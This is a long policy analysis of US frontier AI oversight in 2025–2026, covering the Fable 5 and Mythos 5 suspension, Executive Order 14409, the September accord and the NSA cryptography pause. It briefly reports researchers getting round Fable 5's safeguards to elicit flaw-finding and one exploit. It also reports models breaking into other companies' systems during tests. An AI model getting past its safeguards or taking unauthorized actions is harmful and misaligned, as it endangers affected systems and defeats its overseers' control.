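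Longer frameworks can conceal such changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the traced changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company's own announcement or changelog did not disclose both the change and its direction. That figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as disclosure. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

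SB 53 does not close this gap, because it requires companies to justify a material change but not to list what changed. A company can comply and still leave readers to find the weakened sentences. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and also has a separate framework for legal compliance. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

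An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding for Zhu's figures, on documents that included Anthropic's own, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The headline rates also pool all the revisions, so they do not show whether companies behaved differently once SB 53 was coming.

The law could encourage weaker promises, since a company now risks a fine for breaking one. In February 2026, a month after frameworks became enforceable, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing is at most weak evidence that the law influenced this decision, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason and OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025, when no American law made it binding.

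### Whether disclosure fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026

Stanford's scores fell in 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's rose. The most likely explanation is that companies disclosed less about how they build models and somewhat more about dangerous capabilities. Neither set of scores supports the idea that safety disclosure collapsed after the revocation and returned when California passed SB 53.

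Disclosure by individual companies declined and then recovered, but the recovery came too early for SB 53 to have compelled it. After late and missing model cards in early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all published theirs on release day that November and December, when SB 53 had been signed but was not yet in force. Timely publication became a legal duty in January 2026, but the companies' record did not noticeably improve. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 left out the Pro version.

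Stanford's series cannot show what happened in 2026, because its researchers finished scoring before October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's grades cover the first five months of SB 53 and allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. Converted to grade points, the average for the five American companies fell by 0.20, from 1.72 in December 2025 to 1.52 in July 2026. The average for three Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, fell by 0.43, from 0.90 to 0.47. The estimate is therefore 0.23 points in favor of the American companies, less than the gap between a C and a C+.

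Even that small effect depends on DeepSeek's drop from a D to an F. Without it, the estimate would be −0.10. The Chinese companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because SB 53 is not limited to American developers and might cover Alibaba. The American companies' results do not fit Lawfare's account either. Meta improved, but xAI, which had the most room to improve, got worse.

California's influence on the scores also cannot be separated from Europe's. The European duties began eight weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and the same companies prepared for both, often with the same documents. Bad publicity over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 peaked in the same summer. Models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave every company more to test and report. To measure the effect of one of these pressures, a researcher would need a developer that faced only that one, but all the large American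 developers faced them together.

These figures barely reflect whether companies give government evaluators access. Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they published, and the indicators for outside testing group a government institute with classified knowledge with private contractors that the company pays. A company could therefore replace CAISI with two contractors and keep the same score.

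## Executive Order 14409 and the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The administration ended the reporting requirement in January 2025 but was asking for tests again by the spring of 2026, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and did not release it generally because of its hacking ability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about what the model could do to their industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, recounts the meeting and adds that OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to selected companies and agencies.

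### Opposition to wider access and talk of licensing

At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed offering Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives computing capacity and security as the reasons. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was already discussing new users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

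The request was non-binding, as officials did not invoke a legal power to compel compliance. It had a limited effect at most. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by June. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or Anthropic had gone ahead despite it.

Some officials wanted much more than requests. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release risky models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). A company can't sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The old reporting duty gave Commerce no such say over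 model releases. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of President Trump also urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

### The order that Trump declined to sign in May

The White House's draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes a leaked copy. Most of it directed agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. The part about AI companies set up a voluntary process in which the government could examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners.

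The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Accounts differ on who persuaded him. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an official who blamed a phone call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that the critics found allies at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs, and in the Vice President's office. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the draft.

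Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Musk's position suggests that some opponents objected more to the prospect of licensing than to testing. NIST had announced only 16 days earlier that xAI would let CAISI test its models before release.

The 90-day period also raised a practical problem. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model had gone through the full process, the government would have had about six under review at any time, compared with two under a 30-day period. Industry figures also asked whether a company could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days, and why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws.

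Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefit was worth the delay. They warned that without an agreed process, the government would still seek access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They expected that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under political pressure would improvise and overreach.

### What the signed order provides

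Trump signed Executive Order 14409 privately on 2 June, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The final order shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight over the order, because the final text was otherwise practically the same as the draft.

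Section 3 contains the process for AI models. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
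2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that standard. The NSA's director decides, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who use their early access to strengthen important computer systems.

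The 30 days are a maximum, and they precede the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A company could therefore give the government a model for a week, give its partners the model for two months and then put it on sale. The order does not require the developer to fix problems the government finds or require anyone to publish the results.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under export-control law, and it did so ten days later.

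The table compares section 3 with the reporting duty that Trump had revoked.

| Matter | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(a) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, including planned training | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| What the company hands over | Reports on its training plans, security and red-team results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
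| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | The federal government; the NSA decides which models qualify |
| Publication | None required | None required |

The new order requests access to companies' models, whereas the old one required companies to submit reports. The government can learn more from access because its testers can try things the company did not think of or chose not to do. But under the old order, companies would have reported planned training to Commerce before a model existed, and section 3 of the new order has no equivalent. Section 3 also does not cover biological weapons, though CAISI can still test for them under its own agreements.

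A benchmark of ability can catch a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But while developers can count their own training operations, the benchmark test is classified, so they must approach the government to learn whether a model is covered. If a developer never asks, it may not learn that its model is covered.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's role because the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Since nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, the paper proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none. The omission could benefit some companies, because early access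 to a leading model is an advantage over competitors.

Politicians and analysts disagreed about how voluntary the process would be. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as calling its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". CSIS expected little practical change because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

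### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary process, and a White House official said they had met the deadline. The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The government also gave no immediate details of its metrics or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's next models.

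Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms as attending. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds Google and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor reported that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, so they agreed quickly. This may be because the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way. Meta attended even though it had no announced agreement with CAISI. The published attendance lists do not mention xAI or Amazon, but they may be incomplete.

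The White House decided to show the text only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that other companies, researchers and allied governments were left to guess at its contents. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked for the text's release in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Developers that publish their models' weights have particular reason to want the terms. They cannot later limit a model to trusted partners, so they need to know before release whether the government will object.

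The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because companies could train their models to score low on a test they had seen, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of participation, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision, because the government could publish those rules without revealing any test questions.

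The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under freedom-of-information law, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within about two weeks, the government produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents around the end of October, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

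Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often companies use the framework or whether it has delayed a release. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The clearest delay in the public record is that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed.

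### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, to selected organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

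Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans therefore also lost access, although the directive's text did not cover them.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The two sides disagree sharply about how serious this was.

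Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The eight models it named included its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Administration officials described a much more serious problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

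Anthropic's account has more support, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company named the models it had used for comparison, and it says the government's own testers, CAISI's researchers, judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. That judgment of the original safeguards would be hard to explain if the full abilities really had been open to any user. Commerce has published neither the directive nor the evidence behind it.

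Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. This source said Anthropic's staff were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix a problem. All of these people spoke anonymously, so outsiders have little basis for judging whose account is accurate.

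Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. But the framework was not due for another seven weeks, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow. It had still done much of what the order envisaged. In the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities at once.

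### The legal dispute and Anthropic's objection

Commerce did not publicly name the law it was using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. American export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which explains how the directive could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees.

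The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had only collected information under the reporting duty, also handled these controls. In June it stopped Anthropic from serving customers, and it did so without collecting a report.

Just Security regarded the type of letter as familiar but its breadth as unprecedented, because earlier letters concerned specific buyers and this one covered every foreign national. The letter also relied on a power over weapons of mass destruction to address a finding about software flaws. Commerce might argue that a cyberattack on a power grid could do comparable harm, but it has not done so publicly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

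A company has few ways to contest such a letter. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agency action, and a lawsuit can take much longer than a company can keep a product off the market. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and it is unclear whether anyone challenged the directive in court.

The company did not dispute that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases, but it objected to the standard and the process. It argued that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It wanted Congress to create a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

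Customers objected too. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. They argued that the ban had taken the best tools away from the people who repair software. The signatories were doing more than defending a supplier, since Google competes with Anthropic and, like every large developer, had reason to fear the same treatment.

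*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) placed some of the responsibility on Anthropic. The company had said publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and had long lobbied the government to take such dangers seriously. On this view, officials believed the warnings and applied them to Fable 5, which is Mythos with safeguards that someone might get past.

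### How access returned

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to certain trusted partners, whom Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

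Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials during the talks. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz.

MeriTalk reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and more cooperation. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also made promises about its future work with the government:

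- to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- to have its own technical staff work with government testers
- to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the repairs for independent testing
- to provide computing power for government testing and research

It is unclear which of these changes Commerce demanded and which Anthropic volunteered. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish which ones had satisfied the department, especially on access by foreign nationals. Foreign nationals could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, which is odd if foreign access was the main danger.

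Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A licensing system requires approval before sale, and section 3(c) of the order had ruled out such a system for the order's own process four weeks earlier. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise". He considered it worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

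On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI changed its plans and announced that it would offer GPT-5.6 first only to government-approved partners, then more widely in the following weeks. The request was again non-binding, but this time the company clearly complied. In April companies already knew that refusing the government could have serious consequences, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. By late June they also knew that the government could force a model off the market.

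### Whether the episode discourages sharing

A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government argued that the suspension would make companies less willing to work with the government. The expert asked why any developer would cooperate in future if Anthropic believed the government was acting on inaccurate test results. The opposite argument is that voluntary testing works only when refusing is risky. Londoño writes, as a criticism, that companies that skip the tests will probably face retaliation, but an official who wants more testing might see that threat as useful.

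Both arguments depend on how sharing a model changes the chance that the government restricts it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction would cost a company $1 billion, and that the chance of one is 4 percent if the company shares the model and 2 percent if it does not. Sharing then costs the company an average of (4% − 2%) × $1 billion = $20 million. If the two percentages are reversed, sharing saves it $20 million on average. After the June episode, every company knows that the loss could be very large. This strengthens the incentive to share or to withhold, depending on which chance is higher, but the episode does not show which one is.

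Neither argument fits the facts of June very well. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch, so it was not punished for skipping a test. The evidence against it came from Amazon's researchers rather than from that testing. They found the workaround, and could have done so even if Anthropic had never given government testers access. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic from a restriction, which weakens the case for other companies to cooperate, but evidence that cooperation had caused the restriction would weaken it more.

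CAISI's part in the dispute may even have made sharing look more attractive, since Anthropic says CAISI's researchers supported its view of the safeguards. Government technical staff who already work with a developer can quickly check an alarming claim. Without them, the suspension might have lasted longer.

Companies showed no sign of a general withdrawal from sharing with the government after June. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, and the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the new framework. In September, Google announced early government access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it had not done for its main 2025 releases. These facts support the view that a credible threat makes companies cooperate, but they are not decisive, because models were also becoming more dangerous and five developers had signed access agreements with CAISI before the suspension.

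Companies also kept disclosing unflattering facts. In late July, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. They may have had little choice, since the affected companies could have disclosed the break-ins first. OpenAI's decision in September to publish a Critical rating, the highest in its framework, for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is stronger evidence of willingness to disclose. If Albergotti is right that Anthropic's own warnings helped bring on the controls, OpenAI had a clear reason to describe its model in milder terms.

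A chilling effect could still exist without outsiders seeing it. A company worried about how officials might use a finding could keep cooperating in public while giving testers less time, fewer versions of a model without safeguards, or less candid written results. Bloomberg Government also quotes Chilson's warning that companies will focus on pleasing regulators. They could do so by hiring lobbyists as well as by sharing models, but only sharing models helps anyone find dangerous flaws.

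The best available comparison is with Britain, whose AI Security Institute had no power to take an American model off the market. In September, weeks after the institute had reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5, Anthropic reportedly gave American organizations early access to Mythos 5.1 but not the institute. This would follow from both arguments together, since a company would withhold access from a tester that had published bad news and could not punish it, but keep cooperating with a government that could. Another possible explanation is the rules on sharing with foreign governments, a problem industry figures had raised in May. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it required Anthropic to keep the model from the British.

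## Government requests without legal force in autumn 2026

A White House request, as well as the secret framework, may explain why British testers missed Mythos 5.1. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The administration made two more non-binding requests that autumn. On 29 September six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, and the NSA reportedly asked leading developers to pause their research on breaking encryption. Officials did not publicly invoke a law to compel any company in these cases.

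### Keeping new models from British testers

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, explaining that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

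Formally, this changed only the order of testing, but a late test is much less useful because it can't lead to repairs before release. The British work on GPT-5's safeguards led to such repairs in 2025.

The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the record, because British testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June, and probably on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. The claim could still be true if US agencies had finished first each time, but there is no public evidence that they had.

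Anthropic appears to have complied. When it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This was more than three weeks before the request became public. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), dates the request to late September and says Anthropic restricted the model afterwards, which can't be right because the restriction was announced with the release. Either officials had asked privately some weeks earlier, or Anthropic first held the model back for its own reasons. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic had recently paused some external hacking tests.

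What OpenAI did is less clear. It declined to comment, and no one has publicly identified a model that it withheld. Astra came out two days after Mythos 5.1, and the British institute did test it. If the request was already in effect, it seems to have affected Anthropic more than OpenAI. According to Kommersant, Politico reported that the companies did not object.

Anthropic lost little by complying. It gave up an outside test and some goodwill in London, but no sales. Refusing could have done it far more harm, because Anthropic needed the US government's cooperation to offer Mythos to more customers and had seen in June that the government could take its models off the market.

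The request affected the British institute most. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. Developers submit models voluntarily, so he could not legally require access. Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so the request excluded a tester with far more money than CAISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request had become public 17 days earlier. Anthropic's next system card, in November, included a section on British tests.

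Anthropic gave British testers access before the request, withdrew it afterwards, and restored it once the government reversed its position. This is good evidence that the request mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may also have resumed the hacking tests it had paused.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House accord asked companies to do more about safety, not to withhold something. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and six companies signed it after a meeting with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document has four points:

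1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
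4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts. It does not require a company to report results to the government, give government evaluators access to a model, or publish anything. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while telling no outsider except its hired auditor what it had found.

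Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft had signed an access agreement with CAISI in May and had attended the White House meeting on the August framework, so it was not avoiding the government altogether. It is unclear whether the White House invited either company to sign, and neither seems to have suffered for not signing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it and reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord allows for later laws or regulations, but the companies committed to the measures whether or not any follow. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

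Companies have kept their July 2023 pledges to the White House unevenly, which gives some support to Pascal's doubts. Those pledges at least concerned disclosures that outsiders could look for.

The accord might carry more legal risk than Trump's phrase suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise can count as deception. Five days after the signing, Trump put the commission's chairman and the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such vague promises, and there is no public sign that the commission has tried.

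### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

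Signing took the companies an afternoon, but it took them and the task force nine weeks to agree the dates. The companies then had four weeks to hire an auditor, which is quick for a job that nobody has yet defined. Several things remain open:

- **Independence.** The company hires the auditor. The published commitments don't say whether a contractor that already tests its models, or depends on it for most of its income, would qualify.
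- **Scope.** The auditor is to assess the controls, but it is unclear which models this covers, or whether it includes models that only the company's own staff use.
- **Deadline.** Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.
- **Publication.** No commitment requires the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

A company would seem to meet the deadline if, on 31 December, it signed a contract with a consultant who would review one policy by 2028 and report only to the board. Financial audits avoid most of these problems because law and professional standards define who may do them and what they must cover.

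The deadlines should matter most at xAI and Meta. Anthropic already gives METR deep access for reviews, and could perhaps satisfy the third point by continuing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI or of any such auditing at Meta. A working safety team at xAI or a named auditor at Meta would be a real change, but it could not be attributed to the accord alone, because both companies must also comply with California's and Europe's rules.

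### Cryptography: sharing, then a pause

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are thought too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to threaten that assumption. In private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

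Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government. The NSA also described their disclosure as responsible in its notice of 2 December, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

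No publicly known law required these reports. Even the old reporting duty might not have covered them, because it applied to red-team results on software vulnerabilities, and these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so it is impossible to check how promptly they reported.

The companies had practical reasons to tell the government. Their own systems use the affected cryptography, and they now plan to replace it by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. No single company can replace it for everyone else. VandeHei writes that the private disclosures prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the agency's call to move to the newer standards.

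The government then asked the companies to stop. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, kept their methods secret, and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks. It also argues, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

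Later reporting suggests that the companies accepted a pause, whereas the statement alone suggested that they had accepted only secrecy. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's pause was also recent.

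Even so, the pause may not have been complete. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. But Anthropic may have finished the work before October, or the pause may have covered only research on the older systems. It is still safer to say that the companies partly complied, though they seem to have given the NSA most of what it wanted. Nobody has published the date of the request, so how quickly they acted is unknown.

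Complying this time set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up as much as two-thirds of the American lead in cryptography research, though this is probably an overestimate because the 90 days refers to models in general. Researchers at the companies were frustrated at having to stop just when the older algorithms most needed study.

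The NSA is now considering stricter rules and has shared proposals with the companies. Staff would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Clearances could also shut out foreign employees, some of whom might lose access to their own work. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so seeing findings first could give it time to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it.

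OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said encryption was a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. He may well believe this, but a company that wants the NSA to approve its next model would also have an incentive to say it.

### Where a request worked like a mandate

The requests about British testing and cryptography came closest to working like mandates. In both cases, officials asked a few companies for something specific, and at least some of the companies changed what they were doing. Anthropic ended an unbroken run of British pre-release tests. The companies paused cryptography research that Anthropic and OpenAI still defended in public, which suggests they would not have paused it without the request.

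The accord has not yet worked that way. Companies signed it at once, but they took on general duties that several of them already partly met, and they can still decide what most of those duties mean. Two large companies did not sign and have faced no visible penalty.

Part of the difference is how easy each request was to satisfy and check. A company can withhold a model or stop a project within a day, and the officials who asked will probably notice if it doesn't. Building a safety team and having someone audit its work take months, and a poor team or audit can look much like a good one. On this evidence, informal pressure works better for stopping a company from doing something than for getting it to do something well.

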